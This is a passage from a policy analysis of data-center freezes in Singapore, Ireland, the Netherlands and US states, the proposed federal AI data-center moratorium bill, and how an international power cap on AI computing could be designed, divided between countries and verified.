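Projects that already had approval went ahead during Singapore's pause. Facebook, for example, kept building an 11-story data center of about 150 MW that it had announced in 2018. Market estimates put Singapore's total capacity at roughly 1 GW in 2021, and the government counted more than 1.4 GW in 2024. The two figures may not cover the same sites, but the pause didn't hold capacity at its 2019 level.

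In 2022 Singapore replaced its pause on new data centers with rationing. Companies competed for a small amount of new capacity, and in 2023 the government awarded about 80 MW to Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a partnership between AirTrunk and ByteDance. Their sites had to achieve a power usage effectiveness (total energy use divided by the energy used by computing equipment) of 1.3 or lower. A 2024 plan promised at least 300 MW more, and a second competition, for at least 200 MW, opened in December 2025 with stricter conditions on efficiency and clean energy. Of the policies described here, this is the most like a power cap, because the government decides how many megawatts to add and who gets them.

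Meanwhile, developers were building data centers in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. DC Byte, a market research firm, counted about 10 MW of capacity there in 2021 and about 1,600 MW in 2024. The 2024 figure includes planned projects, and only a few hundred megawatts were in operation.

The pause probably caused some of this growth. Johor is close enough to Singapore that its data centers can serve customers there with almost no extra delay, and operators advertised this. But Johor also had cheap land and electricity, and Malaysia offered tax incentives. Developers announced many of the largest projects in 2023 and 2024, after the pause had ended and the AI boom had begun.

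As a rough estimate, if Singapore had started with 1 GW and grown by 15 percent a year without the pause, it would have added about 520 MW in three years. That is a third of Johor's 2024 total, which includes capacity not yet in operation, so the pause alone is unlikely to explain the whole boom. But it is more than Johor had in operation by then, so the pause could in principle account for every site that had opened. Singapore's rationing after 2022 also pushed demand toward Johor, which makes the effects of the two periods hard to separate. A better estimate would require knowing how many of Johor's customers had first looked for space in Singapore, and operators don't publish that.

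### Ireland

Ireland has the best data on what happens to electricity use, because its Central Statistics Office publishes metered consumption for data centers.

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told grid operators to judge new data-center applications by whether the site was in an area short of grid capacity, whether the data center could provide its own generation or storage, and whether it could use less power on request. This amounted to a freeze around Dublin, where most Irish data centers are. EirGrid, which runs the transmission grid, did not expect to offer new connections there until about 2028.

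| Year | Metered use (TWh) | Share of Ireland's metered electricity | Average draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.2 | 5% | 140 MW |
| 2020 | 3.0 | 11% | 340 MW |
| 2021 | 4.0 | 14% | 460 MW |
| 2022 | 5.3 | 18% | 600 MW |
| 2023 | 6.3 | 21% | 720 MW |
| 2024 | 7.0 | 22% | 800 MW |

Data centers used 75 percent more electricity in 2024 than in 2021, mainly because they already held connection agreements for roughly 1,800 MW when the policy began, about four times their average draw. A developer usually contracts for enough power to run a whole planned site and then fills it hall by hall, so a site with a 60 MW contract might draw 10 MW in its first year and 45 MW in its fifth.

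Growth in electricity consumption slowed from about a third in 2022 to about a tenth in 2024. One would expect this as owners use up their old contracts, but weaker demand could also cause it. Either way, the freeze took at least two years to visibly affect consumption.

Some developers applied for gas connections instead, to generate all their own electricity. In July 2022 the government said it opposed data centers without a grid connection because they would conflict with its climate policy. The statistics cover only grid electricity, so a site that ran entirely on its own gas plant would be missing from the table.

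In December 2025, the regulator replaced the freeze, after about four years, with conditions for connecting. A large new data center can now connect if it provides generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches its full demand. After a transition period, it must also cover 80 percent of its yearly use with additional renewable electricity from Ireland. Ireland never limited the total megawatts.

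### The Netherlands

Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped accepting new data centers in July 2019, because the sites were taking up scarce land and grid capacity. The pause lasted about a year. Amsterdam then allowed growth only in certain districts, limited additional connections to about 670 MW by 2030, and required a PUE of 1.2 or lower.

Data centers' electricity use in the Netherlands kept rising, from about 2.7 TWh in 2019 to about 3.7 TWh in 2021, according to Statistics Netherlands. These figures cover the whole country, so we can't tell from them how much of the growth came from sites that already had approval around Amsterdam and how much came from developers who went elsewhere.

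In February 2022, the Dutch national government froze new data centers that both covered more than 10 hectares and had a grid connection of 70 MW or more. The freeze followed a dispute over a campus of about 200 MW that Meta wanted to build on farmland at Zeewolde. The rule became permanent in January 2024, with exemptions for two municipalities, Hollands Kroon and Het Hogeland, where Microsoft and Google already had large sites.

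The Zeewolde project had received local approval before the freeze. Meta abandoned it in July 2022 after the Dutch Senate opposed selling the state-owned land it needed, so the megawatt threshold didn't decide the outcome.

The rule would be easy to avoid today because it applies only to sites that exceed both thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of about 2,000 square meters for a 10 MW facility implies about 3 hectares of buildings for 150 MW. Even with a substation and cooling equipment, such a site could fit on less than 10 hectares and avoid the ban. The rule suits a government that wants to protect farmland, but one that wants to limit AI would have to drop the area threshold.

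### New York and Texas

The American freezes are too recent to show an effect on capacity. A gigawatt site takes one to 3.6 years to build, so nearly every data center that opens in 2026 was under construction before the freezes began. The freezes are more useful as examples of how lawmakers define what they want to stop.

New York has the first statewide freeze, which Governor Kathy Hochul ordered on July 14, 2026, by executive order. Fortune (2026) reports that Democrats were then trying to address voters' concerns about high utility bills. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the state's environmental agency must set aside certain permit applications from data centers of 50 MW or more. The pause lasts until another agency finishes reviewing the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities.

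New York's order covers sites that "consume or can consume" 50 MW, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state* (2026), so an owner can't avoid it by promising to run a 60 MW site at 40 MW. But Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes several gaps. The order doesn't affect applications that the agency had accepted as complete before July 14, or projects that need only local permits. It also exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or specified research. DLA Piper notes that one exemption is for Empire AI, a consortium that the state set up to provide AI computing for research.

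A developer can also stay below the threshold. At the computation rate used earlier for Vera Rubin racks, a 49 MW site could finish a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about two years, and a 20 MW site would take almost five.

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill on June 4, with a threshold of 20 MW. According to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026), lawmakers shortened the bill's proposed freeze from three years to one. Unlike the governor's order, the bill exempts projects already under construction.

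*Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S.* (Hodgson Russ) predicted that Hochul would probably veto the bill by the end of the year. On December 2, the bill had not yet reached her desk, and supporters were rallying for her to sign it (Dalban 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

Texas stopped new data-center connections to the grid on August 3, 2026. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) announced that regulators must audit every data center waiting to connect before any can move forward. The grid operator, ERCOT, had more than 474 GW of requests pending. Developers will never build most of these projects, so the size of the queue is a poor measure of how much capacity the pause delayed.

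ERCOT had planned to tell developers on August 7 how it had classified their projects for its first group review, but it suspended those notices (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). It then aimed to finish the Texas governor's data center audit by December (Walton, 2026). On that schedule, the pause would last about four months, which is short compared with the years many developers already wait for a connection. The pause applies to grid connections, so a developer with its own gas plant could presumably keep building.

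The audit may be more useful to a future power cap than the pause itself. ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* lists some of the questions, which cover ownership, cooling technology, water, and how far each site will rely on the grid or on its own generation. Inspectors enforcing a cap would want the same information, but they would also need it for operating sites, and the audit covers projects in the queue.

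### Maine and the local freezes

Maine nearly adopted a freeze before New York did. Its legislature passed a bill, LD 307, that would have banned data centers larger than 20 MW until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026. The House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, well short of the two-thirds it needed (Budion 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*).

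Governor Janet Mills supported a temporary freeze in principle. Her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* states that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data center planned for a former mill in the town of Jay. The mill had accounted for about 22 percent of the town's tax base when it closed in 2023. The developers promised more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and local officials wrote to Mills in support. Support for this one project was enough to stop the statewide freeze. A national cap would affect many towns in a similar position, and their representatives would have the same reason to ask for exemptions.

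Interest in freezes has grown quickly. In March 2026, News From The States' *Temporarily banning data centers draws more interest from state, local officials* (2026) counted moratorium bills in at least 11 states. The North Dakota Legislature (2026) later cited a count of 15 for the 2025–26 session.

Legislators are also less eager to attract data centers. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that about 11 percent of recent data-center bills would create or increase incentives, down from about 32 percent in his review a year earlier.

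The bills define a large data center very differently. The Rockefeller Institute lists thresholds of 50 MW in South Dakota, 5 MW in South Carolina and 1 MW in Virginia. Four Vera Rubin racks, with their share of networking and cooling, would exceed Virginia's threshold, while more than 150 would fit under South Dakota's. Most of the bills apply only to new construction, but one in Wisconsin would prohibit existing data centers from operating.

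Local governments have gone further than the states. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) reports that more than 100 local governments had enacted bans or restrictions by August 2026, and that 88 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban. In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, part of the world's largest cluster of data centers, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline carried by DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

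McGuireWoods estimates that $64 billion worth of data-center projects have been blocked or delayed. An advanced AI data center costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, including its computers, so that would be 1.3 to 1.6 GW of capacity. Announced project costs often leave out the computers, so the true capacity could be several times higher. But a developer turned away by one county can apply in another, and the estimate doesn't show how many did.

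This table lists the main American measures as of early December 2026:

| Measure | Status | Size covered | What it would stop | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York executive order | In force | 50 MW or more | Some state environmental permits | When a review is complete, expected to take about a year |
| Texas audit | Ordered in August | All data centers seeking grid connections | New connections | When the audit is complete, planned for December |
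| New York bill | Passed, not signed | 20 MW or more | State permits | After one year |
| Maine bill | Vetoed | More than 20 MW | New data centers | November 2027 |
| Federal bill | Proposed | More than 20 MW with dense or liquid-cooled racks, or any site running AI "at scale" | Construction and upgrades | When Congress passes certain laws |

### The federal moratorium bill

The federal bill is the only one in the table written mainly to restrain AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it on March 25, 2026. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, calls the bill a "reasonable pause" in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity."

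The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) defines an AI data center in two ways. One covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", without setting a minimum size or defining the term. The other covers sites with a maximum rated capacity or peak load above 20 MW, if they can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack or use liquid to cool individual components.

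The second definition, like any limit based on rack power, would include some scientific supercomputers and miss AI servers spread across air-cooled racks of less than 20 kW. The first definition would cover those servers if the government could prove what they were for.

The bill handles divided campuses better than most existing laws. It counts connected sites together if the same company or its affiliates own or operate them, even when several tenants share the buildings. Two unrelated companies could still split a campus and each stay below 20 MW.

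Unlike the freezes in Singapore and Ireland, the bill would also stop work that has already begun, because construction "may not commence or proceed." At Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus alone, it would block almost 900 MW of planned IT power.

The ban on upgrades could matter even more. The bill treats server racks as part of the data center but doesn't define "upgrading". If replacing old racks counts as an upgrade, owners couldn't use new chips to get more computation from the same power, as they could under a fixed power cap. If it doesn't, computing capacity would keep growing by roughly a third a year as hardware improves.

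To limit displacement, the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, so the ban's effect would depend on how far US export law applied outside the United States. The ban would not affect chips already abroad or chips that other countries design and make themselves.

For enforcement, the energy secretary could issue subpoenas and conduct inspections. The secretary would also have to publish quarterly reports on each AI data center, including its energy use, water use and heat output. These reports would give foreign governments much of the information they would need to check American compliance with an international cap.

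The moratorium has no fixed end date and would last until Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the economic gains, and protect communities, consumers and the environment near new data centers. One of those laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly. Congress could repeal the moratorium at any time, but these conditions are so broad that it could last for many years.

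The bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber when its sponsors introduced it, according to an AP report on PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Its prospects have since improved somewhat. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and on November 17 a group of current and incoming House members called for its passage, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House energy committee, supports a national moratorium, according to Food & Water Watch's campaign page *Congress*. But the Trump administration wants more data centers, so supporters would probably need two-thirds of both chambers to overcome a veto.

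### Comparing the results

| Place | Earlier level | Later level | Where demand went | What could continue | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | About 1 GW of capacity (2021) | More than 1.4 GW (2024) | Partly to Johor | Approved projects | About 3 years, then rationing |
| Ireland | 460 MW average use (2021) | 800 MW (2024) | Some developers sought gas connections | Sites with existing contracts | About 4 years, then conditions |
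| Netherlands | 310 MW average use (2019) | 420 MW (2021) | Unclear | Approved projects; later, sites below either national threshold and two exempt municipalities | About 1 year in the Amsterdam area; national ban permanent |
| New York | More than 130 data centers | Too early to measure | Too early to measure | Sites below 50 MW, complete applications and projects needing only local permits | Expected to be about 1 year |
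| Texas | More than 474 GW of requests | Too early to measure | Too early to measure | Operating sites | Planned to be about 4 months |

The figures for the three older cases cover different measures and periods, but all show growth of between a third and three quarters within about three years. The governments restricted new approvals, while owners kept building and filling sites they already had permission for. A government that wanted growth to stop sooner would also have to limit unused grid contracts and unfinished sites, and would probably have to compensate owners who had already paid for them.

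Freezes also tend to be short. Singapore and Ireland moved to systems that admit new data centers under certain conditions, and Amsterdam allowed limited growth after a year. Singapore's rationing of new data-center capacity has lasted longer than its pause, perhaps because companies hoping for a share of the next allocation have less reason to fight the whole policy.

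## Forms a power limit could take and how it would divide computing between countries

The national freezes only stopped new approvals. An international agreement would also have to settle how much power capacity each country could have, which depends first on the kind of limit the parties choose.

### Four forms of limit

| Form | What it restrains | What it leaves open | What inspectors must verify |
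|---|---|---|---|
| National total | All AI computing in a country | How the country divides it among projects | Every site, including small and hidden ones |
| Maximum per site | The largest single data center | The number of sites and the links between them | Which buildings count as one site |
| Limit on annual growth | How fast a country expands | Use of everything already built | Starting capacity and every addition |
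| Declaration threshold | Nothing directly | Any amount of declared capacity | That no large site is missing from the list |

A national total is the most restrictive form of limit, but a government could still concentrate its share in one project. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated in 2025 that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing, OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent and all of China had about 15 percent. In the group's scenario, China pools two thirds of its share in a single national effort, giving that effort about 10 percent of the world total, the top estimate for OpenAI. A national total also needs a rule for computing abroad. If the cap counts only data centers on a country's territory, its companies can rent capacity in another country that is below its cap.

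A limit of 100 MW per site would do little by itself, because a developer could build ten sites and connect them. The parties would have to count linked sites as one. They could adapt the definition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's 2025 draft, which treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on the same job.

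A limit on the growth of data-center power is easier for owners to accept because they don't have to switch anything off. But if each country increased its data-center power by 10 percent a year and hardware efficiency rose 34 percent a year, computing capacity would still grow 47 percent a year, or about sevenfold in five years. Percentage limits also favor countries that already have a lot of data-center power. In the first year, a country with 20,000 MW could add 2,000 MW, while one with 200 MW could add only 20 MW.

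A declaration threshold would require every site above a certain size to register and accept inspections. It would not cap computing, but failing to register would itself be a violation, so inspectors who found an unregistered 50 MW site would not have to prove what its chips were doing. A lower threshold would give inspectors more sites to cover. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, so a 10 MW threshold looks manageable, although the number of large sites has certainly grown since 2023.

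### What published proposals do with power

Published draft agreements almost always set their limits in computation. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds, none in watts. The four are the MIRI draft and three proposals from 2025: *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues).

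| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Prohibits computing speed above | Monitors power consumption to find hidden sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | No limit | Yes |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | Yes |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | No |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ FLOP | No limit | No |

Five of the eight proposals include power monitoring as a way to find hidden data centers. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would also limit computation, and takes some of its principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

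The MIRI draft uses power in three ways, all of them secondary. First, unusual electricity use helps locate chips. For example, the draft suggests sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter to check that none has become a secret data center. It rates power monitoring as very useful for international verification of clusters of 10,000 H100 equivalents or more, and gives it no role for clusters of 1,000 or fewer. Second, Article VII lists "measurements of power, thermal, and networking characteristics" among the ways to check how chips in declared facilities are being used. Third, if inspectors can't establish that the chips are being used within the rules, the owner must power them off and let inspectors verify that they stay off.

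That last provision is a power limit of zero, and it avoids most of the problems of a higher limit. Nobody has to know how efficient the chips are or whether they are training models or serving customers, because a meter on the AI racks should show almost no power use.

The MIRI draft sets its limits in FLOP and H100 equivalents. It bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model, and unmonitored clusters larger than 16 H100s. It also requires approval and monitoring for training above 10²² FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same numbers. The draft reduces the problem of number formats by counting either the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

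Megawatts serve as a threshold in domestic law, as in the U.S. Senate moratorium bill.

*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the investor Albert Wenger's blog Continuations, calls for the United States and China to limit power directly by capping how many gigawatts of additional data centers each can build. Sites of a gigawatt or more would be declared facilities, and inspectors would also keep accounts of processors and memory. Other countries could join and might be allowed to build more to serve their own populations. The post doesn't give a figure for the limit or a rule for dividing it.

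### Equal megawatts, unequal chips

Suppose two countries each accept a cap of 1,000 MW of IT power. Country A uses NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA rates at 227 kW and 2.88 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second. Country B uses Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a 2025 system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips. Huawei rates it at 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it draws about 559 kW.

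The two systems are about equally fast, but Huawei's needs almost two and a half times the power. The table assumes that the network between systems adds 14 percent to their power use in both countries, and that both systems achieve 40 percent utilization.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Systems | 3,860 | 1,570 |
| AI chips | 278,000 | 603,000 |
| 16-bit FLOP in 90 days | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
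| Time for a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.3 months | 10 months |

Country A gets 2.4 times as much computation as Country B from the same cap. It could widen this gap by training in 8-bit format, which would let it finish the run in about a month. Country B's chip, the Ascend 910C, has no circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so Country B would have to keep using 16-bit numbers and would get only a tenth of Country A's computation.

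The tenfold gap is close to a worst case, because Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips support 8-bit formats. The difference in the systems' ages doesn't fully explain the 2.4-fold gap, because NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, which is closer in age to Huawei's system, is about as efficient as Vera Rubin in 16-bit format. But all of these figures are peak ratings, and assuming equal utilization may overstate Huawei's relative efficiency, because developers have spent much longer tuning their software for NVIDIA's chips.

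The cap might not restrain Country B. To use its full 1,000 MW, Country B needs more than twice as many chips as Country A. If its factories can't make that many and other countries won't sell to it, chip supply will limit its computing before the cap does.

### Equal computation, unequal megawatts

To give both countries the same 16-bit computation, negotiators could allow Country B 2,360 MW while Country A keeps 1,000 MW, or they could hold Country B to 1,000 MW and cut Country A to 423 MW. If Country A trained in 8-bit format and Country B couldn't, Country B would need more than 10,000 MW to match it.

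A limit on computing speed automatically adjusts for differences in hardware efficiency. The limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second in *Keep the Future Human* would allow about 90 MW of Vera Rubin racks or 212 MW of Huawei systems at 16-bit precision.

Unequal power limits create a new problem because Country B's larger allowance depends on its chips staying inefficient. If it smuggled in enough Vera Rubin racks to use all 2,360 MW, it would have 2.4 times Country A's computation while its metered power stayed within the limit. If its own engineers designed better chips, it would have to report them and lose megawatts, so it would have a reason to keep them secret. Inspectors would have to identify the chips at every large site, and if they could do that, the parties might as well limit the chips directly.

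The choice also changes the value of export controls. Under equal megawatts, Country A keeps its lead only while Country B can't buy Country A's chips, so Country A would want to keep its export controls. Under equal computation, export controls would no longer hold Country B back, because the agreement would give it extra power to make up for worse chips.

### Which baseline each country would want

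The table shows four ways to divide a world cap of 30 GW, roughly the power that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need. The historical row uses *Why America Wins*, which gives the United States five times China's computing and China about 15 percent of the world's. The equal row gives other countries the same 10 percent as the historical row and splits the rest evenly between the United States and China. The last two rows use each country's approximate share of world population and of world economic output at market exchange rates.

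| Baseline | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for the two powers | 13.5 GW | 13.5 GW | 3 GW |
| Historical shares | 22.5 GW | 4.5 GW | 3 GW |
| Population | 1.2 GW | 5.1 GW | 23.7 GW |
| Economy | 7.8 GW | 5.1 GW | 17.1 GW |

China gets roughly 5 GW under three of the four rules and almost three times that under equal shares. It therefore has a strong practical reason, apart from status, to insist on parity with the United States. The forum post *alesziegler's quick takes* argues that neither country would accept a subordinate position in AI, so any deal to pause would need the same ceiling for both.

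The United States would lose something under every rule except one based on historical shares. Dividing power by population would leave it with about as much as the New Carlisle campus needs today. Many Americans who work on AI policy want to keep the country's lead, and Anthropic argued in 2026 for defending it with chip export controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed a one-sided cap, limiting China's total computing power as a condition of selling it American chips. Kyle Chan told the same committee in April 2026 that the United States would have the decisive advantage if computing were all that mattered. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years.

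Historical shares also depend on what the parties measure and when. *Why America Wins* estimated computing, not power. If every chip in China were as inefficient as Huawei's, China would use almost half as much power as the United States to get a fifth as much computing. China actually uses less power than that because it also has many NVIDIA chips, but its share would clearly be larger if the baseline measured megawatts instead of computing.

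The United States would prefer a late baseline year that included sites now under construction. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that North America had 80 percent of the power capacity in giant data-center projects proposed in 2025. For the same reason, a limit on growth would restrain the United States more than any other country in the next few years. China might do better later, since it can add generating capacity much faster. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* notes that the United States leads in data-center energy capacity, but that China's energy base and central planning may leave it better positioned. A baseline date in the past would be safer, because announcing a future date would give every country a reason to build as much as possible before it arrived.

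Most countries have very little AI data-center capacity. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) projects up to 48.5 GW of AI-focused capacity by 2030 based on announced plans, with 93 percent of it in ten countries. The rest of the world would share about 3.4 GW, while Texas alone would have 12.1 GW. Countries with little capacity would favor dividing the limit by population, or at least a guaranteed minimum that would still apply under a freeze.

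Small countries could also earn money from an allowance they didn't need. Phillips-Robins et al., in *The Compute Coalition* (2026), found that a data center's returns depend more on how quickly it can get power than on energy prices or tax incentives. Under a cap, a country with unused megawatts and a good grid would be very attractive to foreign developers. That would bring investment, but the United States and China could get around their own limits by renting capacity there. An agreement that gave small countries extra allowance would therefore have to count rented capacity against the limit of the user's home country.

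Arms control offers precedents for both equal and historical shares. The 1991 START treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, roughly in line with their existing fleets. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

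An equal limit in megawatts for each country may be the easiest rule for the United States and China to agree on. China could present the deal as parity, while the United States would keep more than twice China's computation as long as its chips stayed ahead. But the United States would have to give up a large part of its current capacity or let China build until it caught up, and the U.S. advantage in computation would shrink if Chinese chips improved.

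### The case for power as a binding limit

A binding cap is most attractive if governments want a large delay soon and can't wait for better ways to monitor chips. Continuations argues that AI systems improving their own successors would depend heavily on adding massive capacity, so even a "coarse but verifiable" limit on new gigawatts would slow this process significantly. The limit would also cover research agents, synthetic data and secret training runs without anyone having to define them. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* estimated that heavily restricting the supply of computing could in many cases cause a delay of 15 to 30 years, even if algorithms kept improving.

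Companies might be more willing to accept such a limit than their spending suggests. According to the findings in the Senate bill, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in 2026 that they would support a pause or an attempt to slow down if others did the same.

The main objection to stopping new construction is that it leaves a great deal of computing in place. New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, enough to finish a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about three and a half months using 8-bit numbers. A limit on additional gigawatts would not prevent that run or the replacement of old chips with better ones. It would greatly slow the next tenfold increase in scale, so it suits governments that think the danger lies well beyond today's largest models. Another objection is that the estimate of 15 to 30 years is one person's judgment about restricting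 computing in general, and a cap in megawatts restricts computing less tightly than a limit on chips.

### The case for power as a cross-check

The alternative is to limit chips or computation and use power readings to check what owners declare. Inspectors would compare each site only with its own declaration, so the parties would not have to agree on national shares of electricity, and differences in efficiency would matter less.

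Suppose an owner declares 2,000 Vera Rubin racks, which can draw at most about 518 MW, including their network. If the meter on the AI halls shows 700 MW of IT power, the extra 182 MW could be running about 700 undeclared racks, and inspectors have a clear reason to visit. Chip records and power meters also fail for different reasons, so an owner hiding racks would have to falsify both. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a forum post, similarly argues for using energy controls to supplement other controls, not replace them. It describes energy controls as weakest where dangerous capabilities are cheap, distributed or hidden.

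The check can miss a swap of one chip for another. An owner could declare about 810 Huawei systems but install the 2,000 Vera Rubin racks, which need the same 518 MW. The meter would show the expected power draw while the site did 2.4 times the declared computation, so someone still has to look at the chips.

Supporters of a binding cap can also reply that power readings used only as a cross-check restrain nobody if the main system fails. Smugglers have already brought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips into China despite export controls. If inspectors lost track of that many chips under an agreement, a power cap would at least limit how many could run at known sites. If a suspicious reading leads only to questions, an owner can delay answering while the chips keep running.

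The parties could deal with that last objection by turning each declaration into a limit. The owner of the 2,000 racks would get a ceiling of 518 MW for its AI halls, and a meter reading above that would be enough to establish a violation, whatever the explanation. If the owner replaced the racks, inspectors would check the new chips and set a new ceiling. The agreement would still divide computing between countries by counting chips, so nobody would have to negotiate a national quota of megawatts.
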